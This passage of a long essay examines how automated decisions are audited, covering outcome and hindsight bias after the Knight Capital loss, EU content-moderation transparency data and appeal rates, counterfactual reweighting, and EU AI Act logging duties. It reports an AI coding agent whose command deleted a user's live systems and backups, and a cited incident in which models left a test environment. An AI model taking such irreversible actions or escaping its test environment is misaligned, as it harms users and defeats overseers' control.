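A good decision can turn out badly, but reviewers who know the outcome find it hard to judge the decision separately. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) showed that people rate the same decision lower when it turns out badly. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated one of the experiments with 692 people. Each read about a man with a heart condition. Either he or his doctor chose an operation that would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants gave the doctor's decision an average of 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. Even participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count rated the decision lower when the operation failed.

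Professional experience doesn't remove this outcome bias. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored the same diagnostic reasoning 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. *Investigators are human too* (Lea, Budworth and colleagues, 2025) gave people the findings of invented hospital investigations and varied only the harm to the patient. Of 41 patient-safety experts, six recommended punishing staff when the patient suffered little or no harm, and ten when the patient died. The numbers are small, and the experts were less affected overall than other participants.

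Hindsight bias is a related error, in which people who know what happened overestimate how likely or foreseeable it was. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants put the chance of the actual outcome at about 61% in hindsight and 50% in foresight. It is easy to make this mistake about Knight's 97 emails. They look like warnings to someone who knows about the $460 million loss, but to staff at 8:30 they were messages of a kind that people generally ignored. Allspaw asks readers of Kitchen Soap whether they would judge Knight's precautions the same way if it had lost $1,000.

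Reviewers can also blame people for the opposite choice. In July 2015 the New York Stock Exchange found a fault in its systems and halted trading for several hours, which is roughly what critics thought Knight should have done. Allspaw (2019) recalls that a *New York Times* opinion piece treated the halt as unnecessary. He and three colleagues had submitted a letter praising the halt as a deliberate sacrifice, but the newspaper didn't print their letter.

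One of those colleagues, the safety researcher Richard Cook, commented under the Knight essay that warning people about hindsight bias doesn't get rid of it, so no review can be fully objective. In the experiment on likelihoods, though, participants who first answered in hindsight lowered their average estimate from 59% to 49% when the researchers switched them to foresight instructions, even though they already knew the outcome. A firm could go further by giving its reviewer the log only up to 9:48, without mentioning the loss, and asking for a written verdict before revealing the rest.

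An AI reviewer might not avoid the problem. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites work by Matsuura and colleagues in which language models judged clinical timelines differently depending on the outcome, a pattern consistent with hindsight bias.

### Whether a richer log would settle it

Knight may simply have recorded too little. Allspaw lists questions that a fuller record could answer, such as which signals led the team to consider reverting the code, and whether they discussed it or one person acted alone. If the log had included the diagnosis, the options considered and the software version on each server, an auditor could have reconstructed much of what staff knew. The version list might even have prevented the mistake, since it would have shown that one server differed from the other seven.

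Some new designs also record a forecast of an action's effects. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an AI system that responds to computer intrusions. It tests each containment measure on a simulated copy of the network, then adds the predicted impact to the incident record. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) proposes a similar rehearsal for AI-written software repairs, on the grounds that an unchecked repair can do more damage than the original failure. At Knight, a rehearsal with that morning's flagged orders could have exposed the danger, though one with orders from June would probably have shown the old code working normally.

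These records would make a review fairer, and a firm that lets software correct its own faults has good reason to keep them. But a list of options leaves out any that nobody thought of, and whoever writes it can make a hasty choice look careful. A forecast is also unreliable if the simulation behind it is inaccurate.

Above all, a log can't show what would have happened if staff had chosen differently. Disconnecting the router at 9:48 would have stopped new orders, but an auditor would still have to estimate how many customers Knight would have lost and what prices it would have got for the shares it already held. The recorded prices are a poor guide because Knight's own trading had moved them. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume, and the price moved by more than 10%. Other traders would also have acted differently if Knight had stopped, and although an auditor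 can replay a policy decision, she can't rerun the market. A firm with thousands of similar corrections could estimate how often each kind works, but this was a single incident.

### A repair by an AI agent in 2026

Software agents now carry out repairs of this kind themselves. Fortune (2026) reported on Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to update a website. A setup mistake on his new laptop left him with duplicate systems to clean up. He managed his cloud systems with Terraform, which can create or delete whole setups and keeps a file listing what it manages. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424*, an outdated copy of that file went back into use, and the agent ran a command that destroyed the live systems behind his course platform, DataTalks.Club, along with the platform's database and its automatic backups. Grigorev recovered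 the data with help from Amazon's support staff.

As at Knight, the repair relied on a false belief about the state of the systems and did far more damage than the fault. An exact log would have recorded a valid command that ran as written. The alternative is easier to judge here, because reading the list of systems before deleting them would have taken minutes and put no customers at risk.

Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it make and execute the changes from start to finish. More human involvement alone might not have prevented the deletion, because Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, traces it to a chain of "small, reasonable-sounding decisions". According to Tom's Hardware, the agent had earlier advised him against running his two sites on the same infrastructure, but he had decided that separate setups weren't worth the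 trouble or cost.

A rule about irreversible actions would have been more useful, but only if it covered the effects of a command as well as the command itself. The design in *SENTINEL-RL* lets the system act alone only if it can reverse the step, and requires a person's explicit authorization before it wipes data. That rule could have allowed Knight's code removal, because engineers can reinstall code in minutes, even though the trades that followed were irreversible.

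### The controls the regulator judged

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls and written procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of trading directly on the market. The SEC could therefore decide its case without ruling on whether the removal was sensible. It found that Knight had no adequate check on orders as they left the router and no automatic block when the firm exceeded its capital limits. Knight also lacked adequate procedures for installing code and responding to incidents. It paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

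Allspaw objects that the meaning of terms such as "reasonably designed" depends on the outcome. By that standard, Knight's controls were appropriate until the day they failed. A Kitchen Soap commenter who signed as JC replied that because order routers are so dangerous, the SEC had required limits at the gateway to the market well before the accident.

JC's argument about the capital limits is stronger than Allspaw's. The $2 million limit was already not connected to the router on 31 July, the day before the loss, and an inspector could have found that without knowing what would happen next. The SEC dated the violation from July 2011 at the latest, though it brought the case only after the loss. Allspaw's objection is stronger against the SEC's remarks that a second technician's check, or a procedure for handling the emails, could have prevented the event. Those precautions stand out partly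 because everyone now knows which server and which emails mattered.

Firms can also treat required controls as paperwork. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that "processes" were in place to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that the controls and procedures complied.

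A written procedure that few inspectors would have objected to could have led to the same mistake. If Knight had told its staff to return to the last working version whenever a new release misbehaved, they would have been following that instruction exactly when they removed the new code from the seven servers. An automatic capital limit would have blocked further orders regardless of what anyone believed about the cause.

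## Automated content moderation in the EU: millions of logged decisions, and how many were right

Knight's staff removed the new code only once, so there are no similar removals to compare it with. Online platforms delete millions of posts and suspend millions of accounts every day, often without human involvement, and in the EU they must file a public record of each decision. With so many cases, an auditor could in principle estimate how often these decisions are right, but the public records are a poor basis for that estimate, mainly because they don't include the posts.

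### What a platform has to record

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 17 requires a company that hosts users' content to send a user a statement of reasons whenever it removes or restricts that user's content. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it and the legal or contractual ground. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that Article 24(5) also requires social networks, marketplaces and app stores to send each statement, without personal data, to the Commission's Transparency Database, where anyone can search and download it.

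In 2025, Facebook removed a picture by a photographer in Czechia under its nudity rules, although the nude person's nipples were both blurred, which the rules allow. The *Transparency Report* (2026) from Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that hears users' disputes with platforms, describes the case. The table shows what Facebook's statement of reasons for the removal might have looked like. The fields come from the European Commission's *API and Schema*, and the entries are invented.

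| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal of content |
| Ground | Incompatible with terms and conditions |
| Explanation | Breach of the adult nudity policy |
| Type of content | Image |
| Source | The platform's own initiative |
| Automated detection | Yes |
| Automated decision | Partially automated |

The field for automated detection accepts only "yes" or "no", and the field for the decision accepts "fully", "partially" or "not automated". Another field holds up to 5,000 characters about the facts of the case, but a tool that failed to detect the blurring couldn't have reported it there.

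On 2 September 2026, the European Commission's counter showed 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. The platforms had marked 43% of them, roughly 1.6 billion decisions, as fully automated. The most common type of violation was "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which gives almost no information about what was wrong. The second most common was unsafe or prohibited products, so many of the statements probably came from marketplaces.

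According to Agence Europe, the Commission found that platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, not in response to reports of illegal content.

### An outside copy of the platform's own account

Platforms write every statement themselves and submit it through a web form or an automated connection. The database rejects a second statement with the same identifier, and the Commission's documentation describes no way for a platform to amend or delete a statement it has filed. This gives some protection against later rewriting, because the Commission holds the copy. But the Commission has only the platform's description of each decision and never observes the decision itself.

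The Commission can change the contents of the database. It runs consistency checks, which it announces on a separate page, and warns that some of them may affect the database. Each daily file comes with a fingerprint, but the Commission publishes both, so outsiders can detect a later change only if they saved the earlier fingerprint. Statements disappear from the search page after 180 days. After 18 months, the Commission moves the daily files into internal storage and publishes only aggregate statistics.

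The database omits the moderated content, personal data and the user's options for appeal. The schema has no field for later reversals, so a removal that the platform has undone looks the same as one still in force. Posts that a platform examined and left alone don't appear, because Article 17 applies only to restrictions. An auditor therefore can't use the database to find out how much harmful material a tool missed.

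The Commission suggests that researchers who need the underlying content request it under Article 40, which gives them a right of access to platforms' data. *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, a study from October 2026, reports that this access has not proved reliable, and instead uses language models to match statements to clauses in the platforms' published terms. This can help a reader work out which rule a platform applied, but not whether the post broke it.

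### Two accounts from the same company

Large platforms also publish transparency reports with totals for each period. These totals should match the database, and researchers have been comparing the two since the database opened. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. According to *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of moderation around an election, that study found that platforms formally complied but left out many optional details, and that their statements had significant inconsistencies with their own reports.

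Until mid-2025, the reports came in so many formats that comparing them was slow manual work. The Commission then imposed a common template, first used for July to December 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the new reports with all 630 million statements that the eight platforms filed for those six months. The table covers actions that a platform took on its own initiative to enforce its terms.

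| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
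| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 million | 48.25 million |

Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and YouTube's advertising side reported numbers of actions reasonably close to the numbers of statements they filed. For users' videos, YouTube reported about 175 times as many actions as statements. TikTok's ratio is much smaller, but it has the largest absolute gap, at nearly 90 million actions.

In some cases, platforms file more statements than the number of actions they report. When users notify a platform of content they consider illegal, the platform must record the source of the complaint. Snapchat filed 1,755,538 statements based on such notices but reported 2,961 actions.

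X's entries are the strangest. It files statements only about illegal content, labels almost all of them "synthetic media", and reports that it made practically all of the decisions without automation on the day the post appeared. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible. X also filed nothing on 52 days of the half-year, and its median delay between decision and statement was 30.9 days, although the law requires platforms to file "without undue delay". Its transparency report was much more complete than its statements, which suggests that separate teams prepare them.

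The automation fields are just as inconsistent. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) noted that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation but marked none of their statements as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues found the same in the new data. TikTok marked about 91% of its statements as fully automated. Pinterest marked 99% as partially automated but claimed very high levels of full automation in its report.

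Part of the problem may be that companies interpret "partially automated" differently. If a person bans one image and software then removes 10,000 copies, one company could reasonably call the removals fully automated and another partially automated. The 43% on the Commission's counter combines reports based on these different interpretations, so it is only a rough estimate of the share of decisions that involved no person.

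A mismatch shows that the two accounts are inconsistent, but not which is more accurate. Trujillo and colleagues point out that companies may count actions differently or assign them to different periods. Even matching accounts could be incomplete, since a platform can leave the same action out of both. The researchers recommend automatic checks on reports before publication and cryptographic fingerprints of the files. The checks could catch a misused template, and the fingerprints could expose later edits, but neither would recover YouTube's missing statements.

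### The error rates that platforms report

The DSA also requires the largest platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated tools are, and the new template requires three. Precision is the share of the tool's actions that were correct, recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the tool caught, and accuracy is the share of all its decisions, including those to take no action, that were correct. Precision comes closest to measuring whether the removals were right. Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures.

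| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Even a system with high precision makes many mistakes at this scale. TikTok filed about 154 million fully automated statements in the half-year. If its 97.6% precision applied to all of them, about 3.7 million would have been wrong.

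When rule-breaking is rare, a moderation tool can be highly accurate even if it misses most violations. Taken at face value, YouTube's three figures imply that about 10,800 in every million videos break the rules and that the tool catches about 16 of them. It would still classify 98.9% of the videos correctly, because most break no rules. Trujillo and colleagues doubt that anyone can interpret the recall figure, because it differs so much from the one for advertisements.

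Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy, which can't all describe the same set of decisions. At that precision and recall, every 100 correct removals come with about 6.4 wrong removals and 5.3 violations missed. That puts accuracy at about 89.6% or higher, because correct decisions to leave content up can only raise it. The reported figures may be averages across countries or tools.

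Calculating any of these rates requires deciding which verdicts were correct, and the result depends heavily on the method. If a company counted every removal as correct unless the user won an appeal, a tool whose users rarely appealed would appear very precise even if many of its removals were wrong. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* found that many platforms don't clearly explain how they compile their statistics. It proposes checking those statistics against the platforms' internal data as well as the public database.

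### What happens when users appeal

In an appeal, someone who can see the post reviews the decision. *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (European Commission, 2026) reports that users had contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems and that the platforms had reversed 30% of them. Those nearly 50 million reversals are mistakes the platforms were willing to undo, and they give some idea of how many decisions were wrong.

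Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that users can also do this when a platform rejects their report of illegal content. These bodies' decisions aren't binding, but platforms must engage with them in good faith.

Appeals Centre Europe's latest figures cover October 2025 to September 2026. The centre disagreed with the platform in 74% of the nearly 5,000 disputes where it could review the content, according to The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content*. The rate was 93% for YouTube, 77% for TikTok, 75% for Instagram and 67% for Facebook.

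The overall rate was 59% in the centre's previous report, which covered April 2025 to March 2026. The mix of disputes has changed since then, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that moderation got worse. The newer figures include about 1,000 complaints about reported scams that platforms had left up, and the centre sided with the user in 86% of those. Without these complaints the rate would still be about 71%, so they explain only part of the rise.

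According to the earlier report, the centre overturned 52% of removals, 63% of decisions to leave content up and 35% of account suspensions, though it had reviewed fewer than 150 suspensions. Its reviewers check whether the platform followed its own policy, including any exceptions it makes with reference to human rights, so the overturn rates are mainly evidence of how well platforms follow their own policies. The photographer's case also involved a choice of remedy. The centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta restored it in March 2026.

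The centre made most of its decisions without reviewing the content. If a platform doesn't supply the post within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default.

| Outcome, April 2025 to March 2026 | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Overturned after review | 1,714 |
| Upheld after review | 1,193 |
| Overturned by default | 7,378 |

Users won 59% of the reviewed cases. Including defaults, they won 88%, but a default shows only that the platform didn't produce the evidence. The platform may have been right about many of those accounts. The error rate across the 10,285 decisions could therefore be anywhere from 17%, if the platform was right in every default, to 88%, if it was wrong in every one. The newer figures have the same problem because they include about 10,000 procedural wins for users and 1,950 that the centre granted to platforms because the dispute fell outside Article 21.

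Other dispute settlement bodies have reported similar results. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives figures for User Rights, a Berlin body that employs Eder and Russo. User Rights found against the platform in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but in 72.1% of those with a substantive review. In disputes over restricted content where it expected the platform to provide the post, missing information was the basis for 66% of decisions.

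Users who win a dispute don't always get the outcome they sought either. By User Rights' measure, content ended up as its decision required in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta's platforms. Eder and colleagues also mention that some platforms struggle to trace a moderation decision from start to finish, which would make it hard for even a willing company to produce the post.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

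People are more likely to appeal if they think the platform was wrong. Someone who loses an account for selling fake watches may open another instead of appealing. The two columns below describe invented platforms that each remove a million posts, receive 20,000 appeals and decide every appeal correctly.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 6,000 | 6,000 |
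| Appeals against correct removals | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 30% | 30% |
| Share of all removals that were wrong | 2% | 10% |

Platform B makes five times as many mistakes as Platform A, but its users appeal against only 6% of them, compared with 30% on Platform A. Both platforms therefore receive the same number of appeals against mistakes, and someone who sees only those appeals can't tell which platform makes more mistakes. B's users might appeal less often because the appeal form is confusing, or because more of its mistakes affect people who don't speak the language of the form.

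Campaigns can also change which decisions get reviewed. Hate speech accounted for 1,433 of the roughly 2,100 posts that platforms had left up and Appeals Centre Europe reviewed, and the centre attributes its busiest month partly to strong engagement from user groups. Those groups may well have found real failures, but they went looking for them, so their success rate doesn't show how often platforms get ordinary moderation decisions wrong.

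Platforms then affect the sample again by supplying the content in some disputes and not others. If they find it easier to retrieve a single post than a suspended account's history, the reviewed cases will include too many posts and too few suspensions, as they do at Appeals Centre Europe.

### Reviewing a random sample blind

The simplest remedy is for an auditor to draw a random sample of, say, 1,000 removals and give reviewers each post, its context and the policy in force at the time. The reviewers aren't told what the platform decided or whether the user complained, so that they don't defer to the original decision. Withholding the outcome would have protected a review of Knight in a similar way.

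If the reviewers would have left 60 of the 1,000 posts up, the estimated error rate is 6%, plus or minus about 1.5 percentage points. That margin is almost the same whether the platform removed a million posts or a billion. For estimating this rate, a random sample of 1,000 cases is more useful than a record of 50 million successful appeals.

Reviewers need more options than "keep" and "remove" if they are to judge whether a decision was appropriate as well as whether it followed the platform's rules. They might prefer a warning label or an age limit, and they should be able to say that the platform followed a bad rule. Two people should judge each post separately, because some cases have no obvious answer. If they disagree about 100 posts in 1,000, it would be too precise to report an error rate of exactly 6%.

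Every statement in the Transparency Database has an identifier that is unique within the platform, so an auditor could draw the sample by picking 1,000 identifiers at random and asking for the posts behind them. The platform couldn't choose which cases to show. It might fail to find some, and the auditor would have to count those separately, as with the default decisions. The sample would miss actions that never reached the database, including most of YouTube's work on users' videos. For posts the platform left up, the auditor would need a separate sample from the platform's own systems.

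### Leaving some cases uncorrected

Reviewers can judge whether a suspension was justified, but they can't see what would have happened without it. A platform can find out by taking no action against a randomly chosen group of flagged users. Suppose software flags 10,000 accounts for mild insults, and the platform suspends all but 1,000 of them for a week. Over the next month, 12% of the suspended users and 15% of the others break the rules again.

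A lottery formed the groups, so they should differ only by the suspension and chance. The best estimate is that suspending people prevented relapses in 3% of cases (range roughly 1% to 5%). Comparing suspended users with people the software never flagged would be misleading, because the flagged users were more likely to offend anyway.

The platform still has to decide whether a small reduction in insults justifies silencing 9,000 people for a week. It also has to watch for effects that spread between the groups. For example, if an unsuspended user provokes a suspended one after the suspension ends, the experiment will underestimate the benefit of suspension.

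### Reweighting the decisions already in the log

Some systems already choose between actions partly at random. If the log includes the probability of each choice, an analyst can estimate how a different policy would have performed without trying it on anyone. The method is inverse-probability weighting, and the estimate is:

V = (1/n) × Σ [q(a_i | x_i) / p(a_i | x_i)] × r_i

The sum runs over all n logged cases. For case i, x_i is what the system knew, a_i is the action it took, and r_i is a score for the result. Here p is the probability that the system would take that action in those circumstances, and q is the probability that the policy under assessment would take it. An action that was unlikely under the system but is standard under the policy gets a large weight, because each logged example represents many that the log lacks.

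A hypothetical platform either removes a flagged post or adds a warning label. It labels 10% of posts that look like clear violations and 50% of borderline ones. Its managers want to know what would happen if it labelled every flagged post. Reviewers score each result 1 if it was acceptable and 0 if it wasn't.

| Type of post | Posts | Probability of a label | Labelled | Acceptable results | Weight of each | Weighted total |
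|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 20 | 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Borderline | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 16 |

A plain average over the 12 labelled posts gives 8/12, or 67%. This is too high, because the platform mostly labelled posts that suited a label. The formula gives 16/40, or 40%. Removed posts contribute nothing, since the new policy would never remove them.

A single case can also change the estimate a lot. If one of the two clear posts had turned out acceptably, it would have added 10 to the total and raised the estimate from 40% to 65%. Small probabilities produce large weights, so the analyst needs many cases and should report the uncertainty.

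Nobody can do this with the Transparency Database. It has no field for the probability of a decision or a score for the result, and it leaves out posts that a platform chose not to restrict. A platform could easily record all of this internally, but only if it did so when it made each decision. Reconstructing the probabilities later requires assumptions about how the system worked.

### When the rule always does the same thing

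The method fails if the system follows a fixed rule. If the platform removes every clear violation and never labels one, the probability of a label for those posts is zero, and the weight, one divided by zero, is undefined. The log also contains no labelled clear violations to apply a weight to.

The 20 clear posts might all have turned out badly with a label, or all have turned out well, so the true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, and logging more removals wouldn't narrow that range. A program that skips the missing cases would still return 16/40, or 40%.

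Many automated corrections work this way. The refund shop's monitor always reverses anything it identifies as a duplicate, so even 10,000 reversals would include no case in which it asked a person first. The log can show how often reviewers disagree with the reversals, but not how well asking first would have worked.

A fixed threshold allows a narrower comparison. If software removes posts that score 0.90 or more, posts scoring 0.899 and 0.901 are probably very similar, so differences in what happens next can be attributed to the removal. This is only weak evidence about posts far from the threshold, such as those scoring 0.99. To learn about those, the platform has to treat some randomly chosen cases differently, for instance by sending 2% to a human reviewer or giving them a milder penalty.

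A platform can't experiment with every kind of case. It shouldn't leave up a credible threat, an image of child abuse or encouragement to suicide to measure the value of removing it, because the people at risk haven't agreed to take part and the harm may be permanent. A platform that knowingly leaves illegal content up can also lose its protection from liability under EU law. It also shouldn't suspend innocent people at random, since some of them depend on their accounts for a living.

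Randomly leaving some cases uncorrected is easier to defend when the likely harm is small and reversible and the platform is unsure which action is better. Duplicate refunds and mild insults could meet these conditions. Someone should monitor the uncorrected cases and have the power to intervene, and the trial should stop if it reaches a limit agreed beforehand. For serious threats, the platform can still compare one fast protective response with another, and blinded reviewers can check a random sample of its removals afterwards.

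## The EU AI Act: duties to keep logs, and Spain's regulatory sandbox

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to file a statement about each moderation decision but barely covers the logs their software keeps while running. The EU AI Act regulates such logs directly, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. It also requires every member state to set up or join a regulatory sandbox for AI.

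High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding whom a university admits. Annex I lists the EU's product-safety laws and covers AI that forms part of products such as medical devices and lifts. The refund shop's agent, coding assistants and Knight's order router belong to neither group, so their operators would have none of the logging duties below.

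Suppose instead that an employer buys an AI agent to screen job applicants. The agent ranks the applications, and a separate monitor withdraws any that look like duplicates. Two sisters, Ana and Alba Ruiz, live at the same address and apply for the same job on the same day. The monitor compares initials, surname and address, and withdraws Alba's application. In the Act's terms, the company that built the agent is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

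### New dates for the duties

The logging duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the duties now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The recitals of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

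Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* specifies that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 19, 20 and 26. Article 73, on serious incidents, is in a later chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems are postponed, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

The Commission can also limit how Articles 9–15 and 17–25 apply to some Annex I products if the law for that sector protects people at least as well. The logging rules for an AI component in a lift may therefore be set by the law on lifts. Under the Act's 2024 text, a system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

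### What a system must be able to record

The 2024 text of Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people spot situations where the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, monitor it after sale, and monitor it in everyday use.

The withdrawal of Alba's application is probably such an event, since wrongly discarding an applicant is one of the risks that put hiring software on the list. But for most systems, the Act doesn't specify which fields a log entry must contain. The log could record "application 882 withdrawn, duplicate" and omit the two dates of birth that would have exposed the mistake.

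Article 12 specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes software that searches for a face in a crowd. The logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer each to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the agent runs on the provider's servers, the provider will usually hold the log, and the employer may hold only what it has downloaded. If an applicant learns after eight months why she never heard back, both may have lawfully deleted the entries. Article 18, by contrast, requires the provider to keep the system's technical documentation for ten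 years.

Even if both companies keep the log, the agent's software wrote both copies, so neither company counts as a second writer.

Under Article 21, a provider must also give authorities access to logs when they make a reasoned request, but again only to logs under the provider's control.

### Corrective actions and serious incidents

The "corrective actions" in Article 20 are steps that a company takes about a faulty product. A provider with reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the companies that distribute and use it. If the system poses a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes and tell the authorities what was wrong and what it did in response.

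The monitor's withdrawal of Alba's application is a corrective action in the broader sense, but Article 20 does not cover it. If the provider later found that the monitor was discarding siblings and changed the matching rule, Article 20 could cover that change. Under the article, the provider would have to report the fix, but would not have to list the other fixes it considered or explain why it rejected them.

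Deployers have a related duty under Article 26. An employer that has reason to think the agent poses a risk even when used as instructed must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. One lost application would probably not qualify, but a monitor that mostly discarded applicants from one ethnic group might. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a likely link between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or the disruption of critical infrastructure.

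Article 73 also contains the Act's best protection for evidence. During its investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The rule covers only investigations, so engineers should still be able to shut a system down in an emergency. A similar rule would have been useful in July, when OpenAI erased the agents' messages by replacing its software store, but Article 73 protects only the AI system itself, not a software store.

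These reports depend on companies coming forward. The Act has a separate reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May, in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission maintains that its rules for such models apply from the start of training until retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher quoted by Soares, calls the Act "product legislation" and sees no consensus on how its powers apply to models still in testing. Article 2 excludes testing before a product goes on the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. A test that was meant to stay inside a laboratory but reached outside systems doesn't fit neatly into either category.

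### The logging articles and the five questions

None of these articles requires a tamper-evident log, a second writer or a record of rejected alternatives. The table compares the Act's 2024 text with the five questions an auditor would ask about a past action.

| Question | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Systems must resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs or performance | Protection against edits by the company that holds the log |
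| Completeness | The ability to record events relevant to risk and monitoring | Any comparison with an independent record |
| Authorization | Names of the people who verified a match, for remote biometric identification | Who approved an action or a rule in other systems |
| Conformity | Technical documentation of how the system works | The policy version and inputs needed to replay a decision |
| Appropriateness | An explanation for affected people on request, for most Annex III uses | The alternatives available at the time |

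A provider could meet the logging articles with a plain text file on its own server. Even if the provider deposited checkpoints, an auditor would need a second system to record events, because of the proof about omitted events. For the hiring agent, that could be the employer's email system, which would show that Alba applied even if the agent didn't log the application.

The Act comes closest to addressing appropriateness in its documentation rules. Annex IV requires the provider to explain its main design choices, including the rationale and the trade-offs. An auditor could find out why the monitor matched on initials and address instead of date of birth, and judge whether that rule was reasonable. She wouldn't learn from the documentation why the monitor withdrew this application without asking anyone, or whether it had the option to ask.

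The lack of detail in the logging rules can be defended, because the same articles cover a system that reads X-rays and one that ranks job applicants, and no single list of fields to log would suit both. Lawmakers left the details to technical standards, which experts can revise more quickly than a law.

Two standards matter most for logs. ISO/IEC 24970, an international project on logging by AI systems, had reached the draft stage by 2025. The European draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The Commission had originally asked for the European standards by the end of April 2025. Once the Commission has published a reference to a harmonised European standard in the Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. An international standard has no such effect by itself. Either standard could recommend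 tamper-evident logs, but following it would remain voluntary.

### How an AI Act sandbox works

The hiring agent's provider could take it to a regulatory sandbox before selling it. Under the amended rules in *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, every member state must have at least one sandbox operating by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. Several countries may share one.

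The provider and the authority first agree on a sandbox plan that sets out what they will develop or test, for how long and with which safeguards. The plan may include supervised real-world tests. For the hiring agent, it might allow a trial with one employer and 2,000 applications, and require a recruiter to confirm every withdrawal. As in the FCA's trials of investment advice, that safeguard would limit what the trial could show about the monitor alone.

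The sandbox authority gives guidance and supervises the tests. The data protection authority also takes part because the agent handles personal data. If either finds a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must reduce it. The sandbox authority can suspend the test if there is no effective remedy.

The 2024 text of Article 59 allows a sandbox project to reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the project serves a substantial public interest in an area such as health, transport safety or public administration. The provider must show that anonymous or synthetic data wouldn't be enough, process the personal data in a separate, protected environment, and keep logs of the processing for as long as it takes part in the sandbox. The processing must not lead to decisions about the people concerned. A hospital could use this rule to test how software scores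 old patient files, but the test wouldn't show what happens to patients when the software acts.

### What the exit report is worth

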